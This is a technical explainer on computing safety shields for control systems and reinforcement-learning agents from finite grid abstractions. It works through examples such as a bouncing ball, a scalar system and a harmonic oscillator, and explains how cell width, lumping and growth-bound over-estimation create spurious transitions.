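# Grid resolution and spurious transitions in shields built from finite abstractions

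## How a shield is computed on a grid

In control engineering and machine learning, a shield is a map from each state of a system to the set of actions that keep the system safe forever. When a controller or learning agent proposes an action, the shield allows it only if it belongs to that set. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, credit the term to Bloem and colleagues, who later applied shields to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. Subtracting reward for every crash makes an agent crash less often, but nothing in the training rules out a crash.

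If a system has finitely many states, its shield can be computed by working through the states individually. This would never finish for a car or a power converter, which has a continuum of states. The usual solution is to divide the state space into boxes, the cells of a grid, and compute the shield on the cells instead. The shield then allows the same set of actions in every state of a cell.

### The system between two decisions

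Brorholt and colleagues use a running example in which a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The state is the ball's height p and velocity v. In the air, gravity lowers v by 9.81 metres per second every second. At each bounce the ball reverses direction and keeps a random 85 to 97 per cent of its speed. Every tenth of a second the player chooses whether to hit the ball, and a hit has an effect only if the ball is at least four metres up. A state is unsafe if the ball is dead, meaning that it is at most one centimetre above the ground and moving no faster than one metre per second.

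The player acts only at fixed instants, so this is a sampled control system, and the time between consecutive decisions is the sampling period τ. For a state s and an action a, let F(s, a) be the set of all states the system may be in one period later if it starts in s and the controller holds a throughout. F(s, a) can contain more than one state because the bounce is random. Other systems can have several possible next states for other reasons. In *SCOTS* (Rungger and Zamani, 2016), the cause is a bounded perturbation to the right-hand side of a differential equation.

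Let φ be the set of safe states. A run is safe if all its states lie in φ. The probability of each outcome does not matter, so a very unlikely bounce counts as much as an ordinary one.

A run records the state only at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, so a trajectory could leave φ and return undetected between two samples. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, point to the standard fix, which is to impose a slightly stricter requirement at the sampling times so that the original one holds between them.

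### From cells to a game

The grid divides each axis into half-open intervals [kη, (k+1)η) for integers k, where the grid parameter η is the cell width. The cells are the products of these intervals, one from each dimension, and each state s lies in exactly one cell, written [s]. The width may differ between dimensions.

The finite abstraction is a transition system whose states are these cells. Its rule is:

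The transition C →ₐ C′ exists if and only if F(s, a) contains a state in C′ for some state s in C.

A cell C′ is a successor of C under action a if a real move under a leads from at least one state in C to a state in C′. If the player leaves the ball alone in mid-air, a state (p, v) moves in one period to (p + 0.1v − 0.049, v − 0.981). All velocities in the cell drop by the same amount, but states with higher upward velocity climb further, so the rectangle becomes a slanted parallelogram. This parallelogram usually overlaps several grid cells, all of which are successors of C.

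Two players, a controller and an adversary, play a safety game on this transition system. From cell C, the controller chooses an action a, the adversary picks any cell in the successor set, and the controller moves again from there. The controller wins if the play never reaches a cell that contains an unsafe state. The adversary represents the random bounce and outside disturbances. It also represents the controller's uncertainty about where in the cell the system is, which causes the most difficulty.

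An algorithm solves the game by deleting cells:

W₀ = { C : C ⊆ φ }

Wᵢ₊₁ = W₀ ∩ { C : there is an action a such that every C′ with C →ₐ C′ lies in Wᵢ }

The computation starts with all cells that lie wholly inside the safe set. Each round removes every remaining cell where, whatever action the controller takes, the adversary can reach a cell outside the remaining set. After i rounds, the remaining set Wᵢ contains exactly the cells from which the controller can survive i periods. Removing a cell can leave its neighbours without a safe action, so the rounds continue until one removes nothing. This must happen because there are finitely many cells and removed cells never return.

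The set W that remains is the winning region. It is the greatest fixed point of the rule, meaning the largest set that the rule maps to itself. Being the largest matters because the empty set is also a fixed point, but a useless one.

An action with no successors would trivially pass the test "every C′ lies in Wᵢ". Rungger and Zamani therefore count only actions that have at least one successor. To forbid an action that might take the system off the grid, their algorithm gives that action an empty successor set.

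The shield can now be read off. For a cell C in W,

ν(C) = { a : every C′ with C →ₐ C′ lies in W }.

This is the most permissive shield that the grid allows. Under any other safe strategy on the cells, the cells that a play can reach all lie inside φ, and each has an action whose successors all stay within this set. The deletion never removes a cell from a set with this property, so the set is part of W, and ν already includes every action that the strategy uses.

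Brorholt and colleagues find that in most cells of the ball game's map, either both actions are safe or the cell is lost. The shield forces a hit only in a small area. Elsewhere in the winning region, the agent can learn whichever action has the lower penalty, either under the shield from the start or with the shield added after training.

### Why the shield is safe, and why it refuses too much

In each state s, the real system uses the shield σ(s) = ν([s]), which allows any action listed for the cell containing s. To prove that this is safe, suppose the system starts in a state s₀ whose cell C₀ lies in W, takes any action a in ν(C₀), and moves to some s₁ in F(s₀, a). Let C₁ be the cell of s₁. By the definition of the transitions, the pair s₀ and s₁ is a witness for C₀ →ₐ C₁. Since a belongs to ν(C₀), every a-successor of C₀ lies in W, including C₁. Every cell of W lies inside φ, so s₁ is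 safe. ν(C₁) also contains at least one action, because C₁ would otherwise have been deleted. The same argument then applies from s₁ and at every later step.

The proof uses only one property of the abstraction, that every move of the real system appears among the abstract moves. Extra abstract moves do not compromise safety, because they only make the controller guard against moves that cannot happen. But if the abstraction lacks a transition C₀ →ₐ C₁ that the real system can make, the shield may allow a and the system may land outside W.

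The converse of the result is false, because a real state may have a safe strategy even when its cell has none. Suppose a car is heading straight for a pillar and is so close that it must swerve now. If it is slightly to the left of the pillar's centre line, it can get past only on the left, and if it is slightly to the right, only on the right. Each position has a safe action, but a cell that spans the centre line has no action that is safe for all its positions, so the algorithm deletes that cell and possibly the cells that lead to it. If the algorithm deletes the cell of the initial state, the designer learns that this grid yields no shield, but not whether the system could be kept safe.

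### What the controller needs to know

Reissig and colleagues turned the property behind the proof into a general definition. Let the real system have states X₁, inputs U₁ and successor map F₁, and let the abstraction have states X₂, inputs U₂ (all of them also in U₁) and successor map F₂. An input is admissible at a state if it leads to at least one successor. A relation Q links each real state to one or more abstract states; on a grid, it links a state to the cell that contains it. Q is a feedback refinement relation if two conditions hold for every linked pair x₁ and x₂:

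1. Every input that is admissible at x₂ is also admissible at x₁.
2. For every such input u, the set F₂(x₂, u) contains all abstract states linked to any state in F₁(x₁, u).

The first condition prevents a controller designed on the abstraction from selecting an input that the machine cannot execute. For a grid, Reissig and colleagues show that the second condition reduces to requiring that the successor set include every cell C′ that meets the set of states the system can reach from C under u. The transition rule given above includes exactly those cells, so no sound abstraction on the same grid has fewer transitions.

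The definition allows a very simple controller. A controller that solves the problem on the abstraction also solves it on the real machine once a quantizer, a device that reports only the current cell, is placed in front of the controller. Reissig and colleagues prove this for arbitrary specifications, of which safety is the simplest. The sensors need not deliver the exact state, and the machine need not store the abstraction, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions. A shield needs only a table that maps each cell to a set of actions.

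Older notions of abstraction, such as alternating simulation relations, do not guarantee that a controller can work from the abstract state alone. An alternating simulation relation requires only that each abstract input have some suitable real input, and the choice of real input may depend on the exact state. Reissig and colleagues show the problem on a plant with three states. Input 1 takes the plant from state 2 to the goal, and input 0 takes it there from state 3, while the abstraction merges states 2 and 3. In the abstraction, the merged state leads to the goal, but a controller that sees only the merged state cannot tell which input to use, and the wrong one may leave the plant where it was. A feedback refinement relation rules out this abstraction because it requires the real and abstract inputs to be the same.

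They also prove that both conditions are necessary. If every controller that fits the abstraction also fits the real system seen through Q, and produces there only behaviour that the abstraction could have produced, then Q satisfies both conditions. For controllers to work from the cell alone, whatever the specification, Q must therefore satisfy the second condition, and the abstraction must include all the successors that condition requires.

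### Two sources of spurious transitions

A spurious transition is an abstract move, or a chain of abstract moves, that no single real trajectory follows. Spurious transitions have two causes, which require different remedies.

The cause that no tool can avoid on a given grid is lumping, the treatment of all states in a cell as one. One action must serve every state in the cell, as with the car, and after each move the adversary may restart anywhere in the new cell, wherever the real trajectory ended. For example, suppose a system on a line drifts right by half a cell width per period. From the cell between 0 and 1 it lands between 0.5 and 1.5, so the next cell is correctly listed as a successor: a state at 0.9 moves to 1.4. But the adversary can continue from 1.9 instead of 1.4 and reach the cell after that in one more period. Repeating this moves the abstract system right at one cell per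 period, twice the true speed. Each transition is genuine, but the real system cannot follow the whole chain. If the chain ends in an unsafe cell, the algorithm deletes cells from which the real system had plenty of time to turn round.

The other cause is over-estimation of the successor set. To apply the transition rule exactly, an algorithm must decide whether any of the infinitely many states in C can reach C′. For the bouncing ball, this is a question about polynomials over the real numbers. It is decidable, but Brorholt and colleagues note that deciding it may take doubly exponential time, and the question becomes undecidable when the dynamics involve, for example, trigonometric functions. Tools that provide a guarantee therefore compute a simpler set that is sure to contain the true one. This set is often a box, as in SCOTS, where a growth bound (a limit on how far two neighbouring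 trajectories can drift apart in one period) determines its size. A box drawn round a slanted parallelogram has corners that no trajectory reaches. Every cell that touches only those corners becomes a false successor, so even the single transition to it is spurious.

Smaller cells reduce both effects. Better reachability analysis on the same grid reduces over-estimation and leaves lumping untouched.

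On one grid for the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues computed the successors in two ways, by simulating sample points from each cell and with JuliaReach, a tool that over-estimates the reachable set. With JuliaReach, they could not establish that any safe strategy existed, and they suggest that the tool's conservatism may be the reason. Sampling gave a shield that, with enough sample points, passed every statistical test. However, sampling can miss real transitions, which leaves the adversary fewer moves and makes a safe strategy easier to find. The method of computing successors can therefore determine whether a shield exists on a given grid, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to each method's error.

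### Three tools

The three tools that recur in this literature differ mainly in how they build the abstraction. The earliest, *PESSOA* (Mazo, Davitian and Tabuada, 2010), reduces the design of control software to a problem on a finite-state model. Its models match the real system only approximately. For unstable systems such as an inverted pendulum, it relies on an approximate form of the alternating simulation described above (Borri, 2017, *Formal Methods for the Control of Large-scale Networked Nonlinear Systems*).

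SCOTS, which Rungger and Zamani released in 2016, builds its abstraction on feedback refinement relations and over-estimates every successor set. Its controllers therefore keep the full guarantee on the original system and require only the grid cell that contains the current state. SCOTS accepts nonlinear differential equations with perturbations and measurement errors.

The newest tool, Uppaal Coshy (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, *UPPAAL COSHY*, 2025), is built into the model checker Uppaal and handles a much wider class of models, including those with random jumps and calls to external program code. To do so, it simulates from a finite set of points in each cell, which under-estimates the transitions. The soundness proof therefore does not apply to the shield it returns, so the user checks the shield with statistical tests instead.

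### The trade-off

A wide cell holds states that behave very differently, so its image under an action is large and touches many cells. This gives the adversary many moves and shrinks the winning region. The shield stays safe but forbids harmless actions, and on a coarse enough grid it forbids every action. Brorholt and colleagues report that, for the ball in Coshy, a coarser grid gives a less permissive shield or one with no safe action anywhere. Narrow cells fix this, but the algorithm must compute and store successors for every cell and every action, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Cell width is not the only factor. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) attributes much of the conservatism to grids whose edges run across the natural motion of the system. In extreme cases, no grid in the original coordinates gives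 a shield, while a simple grid in transformed coordinates does.

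## Two small examples worked by hand

Lumping states together is easiest to see in systems small enough to solve by hand. The successor sets in both systems below are exact, so any precision lost comes from using one cell to represent many states.

The first system has a single state variable x and the rule

x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with u = −0.5, 0 or 0.5,

where x⁺ is the state one period later. The safe set is [−2, 2). Left alone, x grows by half each period, and the controller has to push it back towards zero.

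From any state above 1, the system eventually leaves the safe set whatever inputs are chosen. If x = 1 + d with d > 0, the input u = −0.5 gives the next state 1 + 1.5d, so the distance past 1 grows by half every period, and the other two inputs make it grow faster. A state at 1.1 leaves the safe set after six periods. At x = 1, the input −0.5 keeps the state at 1, and from states between 0 and 1 it leads to a state between −0.5 and 1. The negative side is symmetric, so the true winning region is the interval from −1 to 1, ends included. Removing the input 0 would not change this region, but a small disturbance of up to δ per step would move its ends to ±(1 − 2δ).

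### Six cell widths

Input u maps a cell [a, b) exactly onto [1.5a + u, 1.5b + u). By symmetry, following the right-hand half is enough.

At η = 0.4 the game starts with ten cells, five on each side. The best input for every cell from 0.8 upwards is −0.5, and the deletions run inwards like this:

1. The cell [1.6, 2) goes to [1.9, 2.5), which sticks out of the safe set. The algorithm deletes it.
2. The cell [1.2, 1.6) goes to [1.3, 1.9), which overlaps the cell just deleted, so it goes too.
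3. The cell [0.8, 1.2) goes to [0.7, 1.3), which overlaps [1.2, 1.6), and it follows.
4. The cell [0.4, 0.8) goes to [0.1, 0.7), which stays among the remaining cells. The deletions stop.

The winning region is [−0.8, 0.8). The abstraction excludes the cell [0.8, 1.2) because of a chain of transitions that no real trajectory follows. The chain leaves the safe set in three moves, whereas under the same input even the real state in that cell that leaves fastest needs four. Excluding the cell is still correct, because it contains states such as 1.1 that really are losing, but this also excludes the states between 0.8 and 1, which are safe.

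The other widths work the same way. At η = 1.2 only two cells fit into the safe set. The cell [0, 1.2) goes to [−0.5, 1.3), which extends 0.1 past the cell's upper edge, so the algorithm deletes both cells in the first round. At η = 1 the cell [0, 1) goes to [−0.5, 1), which stays within the upper edge. The table gives all six results. Its last column is the number of inputs the shield allows, averaged over the cells of the winning region. For the exact shield, which uses the precise value of x, the average is 2.

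| Cell width η | Cells in the safe set | Rounds that delete cells | Winning region | Inputs allowed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | 1 | empty | none |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | [−1, 1) | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 3 | [−0.8, 0.8) | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 3 | [−0.9, 0.9) | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | [−1, 1) | 1.80 |
| 0.15 | 26 | 4 | [−0.9, 0.9) | 1.83 |

A short calculation explains the fourth column. Suppose the region is [−Kη, Kη) for some whole number K. Under u = −0.5, its rightmost cell reaches up to 1.5Kη − 0.5, which is at most Kη exactly when Kη ≤ 1. The cells further in do not cross Kη either, since the same input never sends a cell between 0 and 1 past its right-hand edge. So for any width up to 1, the winning region consists of all the cells that fit between −1 and 1, and the loss on each side is less than one cell.

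No sound shield on the same grid could keep more cells, because it must exclude every cell that contains a losing state. Letting the adversary restart anywhere in a cell excludes no further cells here, because the push holds the whole cell in place, so restarting at its outer edge does not help the adversary.

### When a finer grid does worse

The computed winning region does not grow steadily as the cells shrink. Four cells of width 1 recover all of the true region except the single point x = 1, while ten cells of width 0.4 lose a fifth of it. Reducing the width from 0.2 to 0.15 also makes the computed region smaller. The result depends on whether a cell edge falls on the true boundary at x = 1, and widths of 1 and 0.2 happen to put one there. Someone who tried 1.2 and then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15 would see a plausible, slightly uneven convergence and might never learn that width 1 recovers almost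 the whole region.

Two cells can also be enough in less tidy systems. Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, study how much information a controller needs to keep a system inside a given set. In one of their examples, the set is [−4, 4] and the system is x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w, where the input u lies in [−1, 1] and the disturbance w in [−3, 3]. They cover the set with two cells and apply u = 1 on [−4, 0] and u = −1 on [0, 4]. From [0, 4], halving the state gives [0, 2], the input shifts this to [−1, 1], and the disturbance spreads it over exactly [−4, 4]. The controller needs to know only the sign of x, which takes one bit per period.

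But these results depend on a lucky alignment of the grid. At η = 0.2 the outermost winning cell, [0.8, 1), maps to [0.7, 1), which avoids the next cell only because cells are half-open. If cells were closed and shared their edges, the single point x = 1 would make [1, 1.2] a successor, and the winning region would shrink to 0.8 on each side. At η = 1 it would vanish. Any rounding error or disturbance at that edge has the same effect, so the perfect scores in the table are a poor guide to what a tool would report on a real machine.

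The last column follows a different pattern from the fourth. At width 1 the shield finds practically the whole winning region but leaves no choice inside it. In [0, 1) it allows only −0.5, because u = 0 could move a state near 1 up to 1.5. At width 0.2 it allows all three inputs near zero. A designer who compared the grids only by how much of the state space they declare safe would rate them equal, but a learning agent would have nothing to learn under the width-1 shield.

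### Why splitting cells never hurts

When the cell size in the table drops from 1.2 to 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.2, or from 0.3 to 0.15, every old cell is a union of new ones, and the winning region does not shrink. *Quantitative Analysis of Smart Contracts* (2018) defines a refined partition the same way for games with numerical values, and there too refining brings the lower and upper bounds on the value closer together.

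Let W be the winning region on the coarse grid, and suppose we split every cell. Let c be a small cell inside a winning cell C, and let a be an action that the coarse shield allows in C.

- The states reachable from c under a are among those reachable from C under a, because c is part of C. So they all lie in W.
- Every small cell that contains one of these states lies inside a single coarse cell, and that coarse cell belongs to W.
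- So the small cells that make up W are all safe, and each has an action whose successors stay among them. The deletion rule never removes a cell from such a set.

The new winning region therefore contains the old one, and every action allowed in C is still allowed in each of its parts. The second step fails when the width goes from 0.2 to 0.15, because the small cell [0.9, 1.05) crosses an old edge and overlaps both a winning cell and a losing one.

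The argument also requires the successor sets to shrink with the cell. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume this in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis*, for a method that uses several grids at once. They note that many numerical over-estimates satisfy the assumption, including growth bounds and decomposition functions (which give the corners of a box around the successors). Simulation from sample points, as in Uppaal Coshy, need not satisfy it. The sample points of a small cell may catch a move that those of the large cell missed, and splitting can then shrink the region by correcting that error.

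The period has to stay the same as well. Hsu and colleagues use layers of grids in which the period doubles whenever the cell width doubles, and they point out that there may then be no feedback refinement relation between two layers. Their algorithm compares the layers only through the finest grid, where it stores each round's result.

The rule also doesn't hold for every kind of abstraction. Some abstractions of random systems give each transition an interval that contains its probability. *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) warns that a finer partition can then leave some states with a weaker guarantee. This can happen when an unsafe cell that is reached with probability at most 0.1 is split in two. Depending on the starting state, either half may be reached with probability up to 0.1, so the intervals alone allow a total of 0.2.

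Halving the cell width never shrinks the winning region, but it doesn't always enlarge it. Going from 0.3 to 0.15 leaves the region's edge at 0.9, and only the next halving, to 0.075, moves it out to 0.975. When the winning region is too small, the method in *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings* (2018) splits the cells just outside the region that have some move into it, "with the hope" that the region will grow.

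Mattila, Mo and Murray (2015), in *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis*, use a second, optimistic abstraction to choose which cells to split. It allows a move if at least one state in the cell can make it. Cells that lose even in this abstraction are hopeless, and the algorithm splits only cells that are neither winning nor hopeless. In the scalar example at η = 0.4, the optimistic abstraction rules out no cells, since even [1.6, 2) contains a state, 1.6, that stays in its cell for one more period. At η = 0.2, every cell from 1.4 outwards is hopeless, and the undecided band on the right is [1, 1.4).

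### An oscillator that never hits its obstacle

In the scalar example the controller could hold a cell in place, but the example in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* has no control input. The system is a harmonic oscillator, such as a frictionless mass on a spring, with position p and velocity v both in [−2, 2). Its state moves around the origin in a circle at one radian per unit of time. The unsafe set is a disc centred at the origin, so a state that starts outside the disc keeps its distance from the origin and never enters the disc.

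The grid has cells of width 1, sixteen in all, and the period is 1.2, so the state turns by about 69 degrees between samples:

(p, v) → (0.362p + 0.932v, −0.932p + 0.362v).

Before the first round, the four cells that meet at the origin are removed because each contains part of the disc. The remaining twelve cells form a ring.

The first round removes the eight ring cells that are not corners. The cell [1, 2) × [−1, 0) contains the state (1, −0.1), which moves to (0.27, −0.97), inside one of the four central cells. There is no other action to try, so the cell is removed. The cell above it contains (1, 0.1), which moves to (0.46, −0.90), in the same central cell. The other six follow by symmetry.

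The second round deletes the corner cells. For example, the cell [1, 2) × [1, 2) contains the point (1.2, 1.2), which moves to (1.55, −0.68), in a cell that the first round deleted. No cells remain, so the algorithm reports that the oscillator cannot be kept safe from any starting state.

The path behind this verdict starts at (1.2, 1.2), 1.70 from the origin. The real state moves to (1.55, −0.68), still 1.70 away, but the adversary may continue from (1, −0.1), which lies in the same cell at a distance of 1.00. One period later the state is at (0.27, −0.97), in a central cell, and from there the adversary may continue from a point inside the disc. The path gets closer to the origin only when the adversary swaps one state for another in the same cell.

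Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, calls a system robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, its trajectories never reach the unsafe set even when their velocity deviates from the prescribed one by up to ε. The oscillator is safe but not robustly safe, because a steady inward push of size ε, however small, brings an orbit of radius R to a disc of radius r after a time (R − r)/ε. The adversary's restarts act like such a push. In the scalar example, every state strictly between −1 and 1 has some margin and only the two end points have none, which is why the grid lost only a strip at the edge.

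Smaller cells slow the drift, since a restart can shift the state by at most the diagonal of a cell, but they do not stop it. Consider the winning region of any finite grid, with leaving the square counted as unsafe. One period rotates this region about the origin, and the rotated region must lie inside the original. Rotation preserves area, so the rotated region fills the original except for a set of zero area. Since 1.2 radians is not a rational fraction of a full turn, repeated rotations come arbitrarily close to every angle, so the region must look the same from every angle. Only discs and rings have this symmetry, and a finite collection of boxes has straight edges, so the region must be empty. Refining the grid therefore cannot produce a winning region, even with exact successors and unlimited computation.

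Over-estimating the successor sets would make this worse. The smallest axis-aligned box around a cell turned by 69 degrees is 1.29 times as wide as the cell. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, shows that when each step puts a new box around the result, the boxes can grow without limit even where the exact iteration converges. For this rotation, they would be about thirteen times as wide after ten periods. A grid limits this growth to some extent because it covers each image with small cells instead of one large box.

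The oscillator itself is still easy to keep safe. The ring between the disc and a circle of radius 2 maps onto itself, so a single cell of that shape would be enough. The cells of a polar grid follow the ring.

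## Derived bounds on where a cell can go: growth bounds

In both hand-worked examples, a formula gave the next state, so the successor sets were exact. For most systems, only a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u) is available. A computer can solve it from one starting point at a time, but a cell contains infinitely many. SCOTS solves it once per cell and input, starting from the cell's centre. It then uses a growth bound, which is an upper limit on how far any other trajectory from the cell can be from this one at the end of the period.

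### Definition and derivation

Let φ(τ, p, u) be the state that the undisturbed system reaches from p after one period τ under the constant input u. The real system may deviate from it, because a disturbance can change the i-th component of the velocity by up to wᵢ at any moment. Reissig and colleagues call a function β a growth bound if β(r, u) never decreases when r increases, and if

|ξ(τ) − φ(τ, p, u)| ≤ β(|ξ(0) − p|, u)

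for every real trajectory ξ and every point p that start in the region of interest. Here r and β are vectors with one entry per state variable, and the inequality holds entry by entry. A car's position and heading therefore get separate bounds.

To find such a function, take a real trajectory ξ and an undisturbed one x under the same input, and let eᵢ = |ξᵢ − xᵢ| be the gap between them in the i-th variable. By the mean value theorem,

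fᵢ(ξ, u) − fᵢ(x, u) = Σⱼ Dⱼfᵢ(y, u) · (ξⱼ − xⱼ),

where Dⱼfᵢ is the partial derivative of fᵢ with respect to the j-th variable and y is some point on the line between the two states. These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix of f.

Suppose ξᵢ is the larger of the two. The term with j = i is then Dᵢfᵢ times the gap eᵢ itself. If that derivative is negative, it really does pull the trajectories together, and the bound can make use of this. In the other terms, ξⱼ − xⱼ may have either sign, so only the absolute value of the derivative is safe. This gives the rule for a matrix L(u):

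- Lᵢᵢ(u) ≥ Dᵢfᵢ(x, u), with its sign;
- Lᵢⱼ(u) ≥ |Dⱼfᵢ(x, u)| for j ≠ i.

Both must hold for all relevant states x. Each gap then grows at a rate of at most Σⱼ Lᵢⱼeⱼ + wᵢ.

Now let ζ be the solution of ζ̇ = Lζ + w with ζ(0) = r, where r is at least as large as the initial gaps. At the first moment when some eᵢ draws level with ζᵢ, every other gap is still no larger than its own ζⱼ. Since the off-diagonal entries of L are not negative, eᵢ cannot be growing faster than ζᵢ at that moment, so it does not overtake. (Reissig and colleagues make the argument strict by letting ζ grow a little faster and then shrinking the extra to zero.) Solving for ζ at time τ gives the growth bound:

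β(r, u) = e^{L(u)τ} r + ∫₀^τ e^{L(u)s} w ds.

The exponential of a matrix M is the sum I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 and so on. The first term of β is the initial gap, stretched for a whole period. The integral adds up the effects of the disturbance, since a push s time units before the end of the period is stretched by e^{Ls} by the end.

Keeping the sign of the diagonal entries of L can make the growth bound much tighter. Take ẋ = −x with w = 0.1, a period of 1 and a cell of half-width 0.5. With L = −1, β is 0.184 + 0.063 = 0.247, so the cell shrinks to about half its size. With the absolute value, L = 1, β is 1.53. The signed bound is exact in one dimension when the derivative is constant. It would also give the factor 1.5 in the scalar example if the rule in that example came from a sampled differential equation.

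The bound w can also account for input errors. In Reissig and colleagues' aircraft-landing problem, the thrust may be off by up to 5,000 newtons and the angle of attack by up to a quarter of a degree. For their 60-tonne aircraft, they convert these errors into an acceleration error of at most 0.108 metres per second squared, which becomes the first entry of w.

Measurement error is a separate quantity, z. If the sensor can be wrong by up to z in each variable, the state may lie up to z outside the reported cell, and the next reading may also be wrong by up to z. The algorithm below therefore includes z twice.

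### The successor algorithm in SCOTS

Rungger and Zamani give the whole construction in eight short lines. Their cells are closed boxes centred on grid points, with half-width r = η/2. For every cell and every input u of the input grid, SCOTS does the following:

1. It inflates the radius: r′ = β(r + z, u).
2. It integrates the centre c of the cell over one period: c′ = φ(τ, c, u).
3. It collects every cell that shares at least one point with the box c′ ± (r′ + z).
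4. If all the collected cells lie on the grid, they become the successor set. If one of them is an overflow cell, the input is not available in this cell.

The collection includes every real move. If the sensor reports the cell around c, the true state is within r + z of c, so one period later it is within r′ of c′, whatever the disturbance did. The next reading is then within r′ + z of c′, and any cell that contains it is in the collection. This is the second condition of a feedback refinement relation.

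The procedure needs only one integration per cell and input. The growth bound takes even less computation, because L depends on the input but not on the cell, so one evaluation of β per input is enough for the whole grid.

### Conditions for soundness

The proof assumes that L bounds the Jacobian on a convex set K′, which Reissig and colleagues require to contain every trajectory, including the disturbed ones, from its start to time τ. K′ must be convex because the point y in the mean value theorem lies between the two trajectories, possibly at a state neither visits.

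If L bounds the derivative only over the cell, the computed box can miss reachable states. An example is ẋ = x² with the cell from 0.9 to 1.1 and a period of 0.3. The derivative of x² is 2x, which is at most 2.2 in the cell. With L = 2.2, the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.193 and the centre moves to 1.429, so the box ends at 1.622. But the state 1.1 moves to 1.642. If a cell edge lies between 1.622 and 1.642, the abstraction lacks a real transition and is unsound. Because trajectories go as high as 1.642, L has to be about 3.3. The radius is then 0.269, and the box contains every successor.

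SCOTS takes the equation ζ̇ = Lζ + w from the user, who has to work out L by hand. Rungger and Zamani list support for finding tight matrices as future work. A mistake in a derivative would produce an abstraction with missing transitions, without any warning.

The theorem also relies on the exact φ and β, whereas SCOTS computes both with a Runge–Kutta scheme, which advances the solution in a few short steps, and does not enlarge the box to cover the error. For the vehicle in their paper, Rungger and Zamani use five steps of 0.06. The error is usually tiny. For the oscillator of the previous section, a fourth-order scheme with five steps misplaces the centre by less than 0.0001 on a grid with cells of width 1. It also makes the radius slightly too small, because it cuts off a series whose terms are all positive. A strict guarantee needs an upper bound on these errors, which the user can add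 to r′.

### The oscillator: 3.32 against 1.29

The oscillator has ẋ = y and ẏ = −x, so its Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The rule for L replaces −1 with 1. The exponential of the resulting matrix has cosh τ on the diagonal and sinh τ off it. A square cell with half-width ½ in both directions therefore gets the radius

½(cosh τ + sinh τ) = ½e^τ.

At τ = 1.2, the box is 3.32 times as wide as the cell. The true motion has cos τ and ± sin τ in place of the hyperbolic functions, so the smallest box around the rotated cell is cos 1.2 + sin 1.2 = 1.29 times as wide as the cell.

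On a grid of unit cells, an interval of length 3.32 touches four or five cells, and one of length 1.29 touches two or three. So a cell has between 16 and 25 successors with the growth bound, and between 4 and 9 with the smallest box. If the grid of the previous section continues past the edge of the square, the cell [0, 1) × [1, 2) has 20 successors with the growth bound and 6 with the smallest box. The rotated cell itself overlaps only 5 cells.

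Comparing areas shows how much each source of looseness contributes. The rotated cell still has area 1. Drawing an upright box around it raises the area to 1.68, which is unavoidable for any method that encloses the image in one such box. The growth bound raises it to 11.0, and the further increase comes entirely from the lost minus sign. The matrix L describes a system in which a displacement pushes the velocity further in its own direction, so trajectories separate exponentially. In the real oscillator, the spring pulls the displacement back and the distance between trajectories stays constant.

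Over a short period the sign hardly matters, because the displacement has had little time to act on the velocity and through it on itself. The widths of the two boxes differ by roughly τ² for small τ:

| Period τ | Width, growth bound | Width, smallest box | Average successors, growth bound | Average successors, smallest box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
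| 0.6 | 1.82 | 1.39 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| 1.2 | 3.32 | 1.29 | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| 2.4 | 11.0 | 1.41 | 145 | 5.8 |

After a full turn, every state is back where it started, and the growth bound gives a box 535 cells wide.

The averages in the table come from the fact that a box of width b, placed at random on a grid of width η, touches b/η + 1 cells along each axis on average. In *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017) use this formula to predict the size of an abstraction before computing it. Their predictions for a double pendulum were off by less than 2 per cent.

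The box is too large by about one cell width on each side, so refining the grid shrinks the adversary's extra reach in proportion to the cell width. It does not reduce the number of successors per cell, because the ratio of 3.32 does not depend on η.

This no longer holds when there is a disturbance. If the disturbance can change both velocities by up to w₀, the integral adds 2.32w₀ to the radius at τ = 1.2, while the true reach of the disturbance is 1.57w₀. The excess of 0.75w₀ is the same on every grid, so however fine the grid, the shield guards against a disturbance nearly 50% stronger than the real one. The disturbance also enlarges the successor sets. With w₀ = 0.05, the average number of successors is 21 at η = 1 and 44 at η = 0.1.

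### Tighter growth bounds

Some of the looseness comes from using one matrix L for all inputs instead of a separate one for each input. In the vehicle model of Reissig and colleagues, the state is a position in the plane and a heading, and the inputs are speed and steering angle. Two cars under the same inputs drift apart only because their headings differ, at a rate of at most the speed times the difference in heading, times a factor that depends on the steering angle. At standstill the cell does not grow. At the highest speed and sharpest steering on the input grid, the position half-width grows from 0.1 to about 0.129 in one period of 0.3.

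Reissig and colleagues compared this bound with a cruder one that uses the largest L over all inputs, so that even a parked car gets the maximum growth. The abstraction had 37,266,181 transitions with the first bound and 43,288,873 with the second, an increase of 16 per cent. The task was to patrol forever between two regions of a maze without touching the walls, and it was solvable only on the first abstraction. The extra transitions, all of them spurious, made it unsolvable on the second, presumably because in a narrow corridor one extra cell to the side is already a wall.

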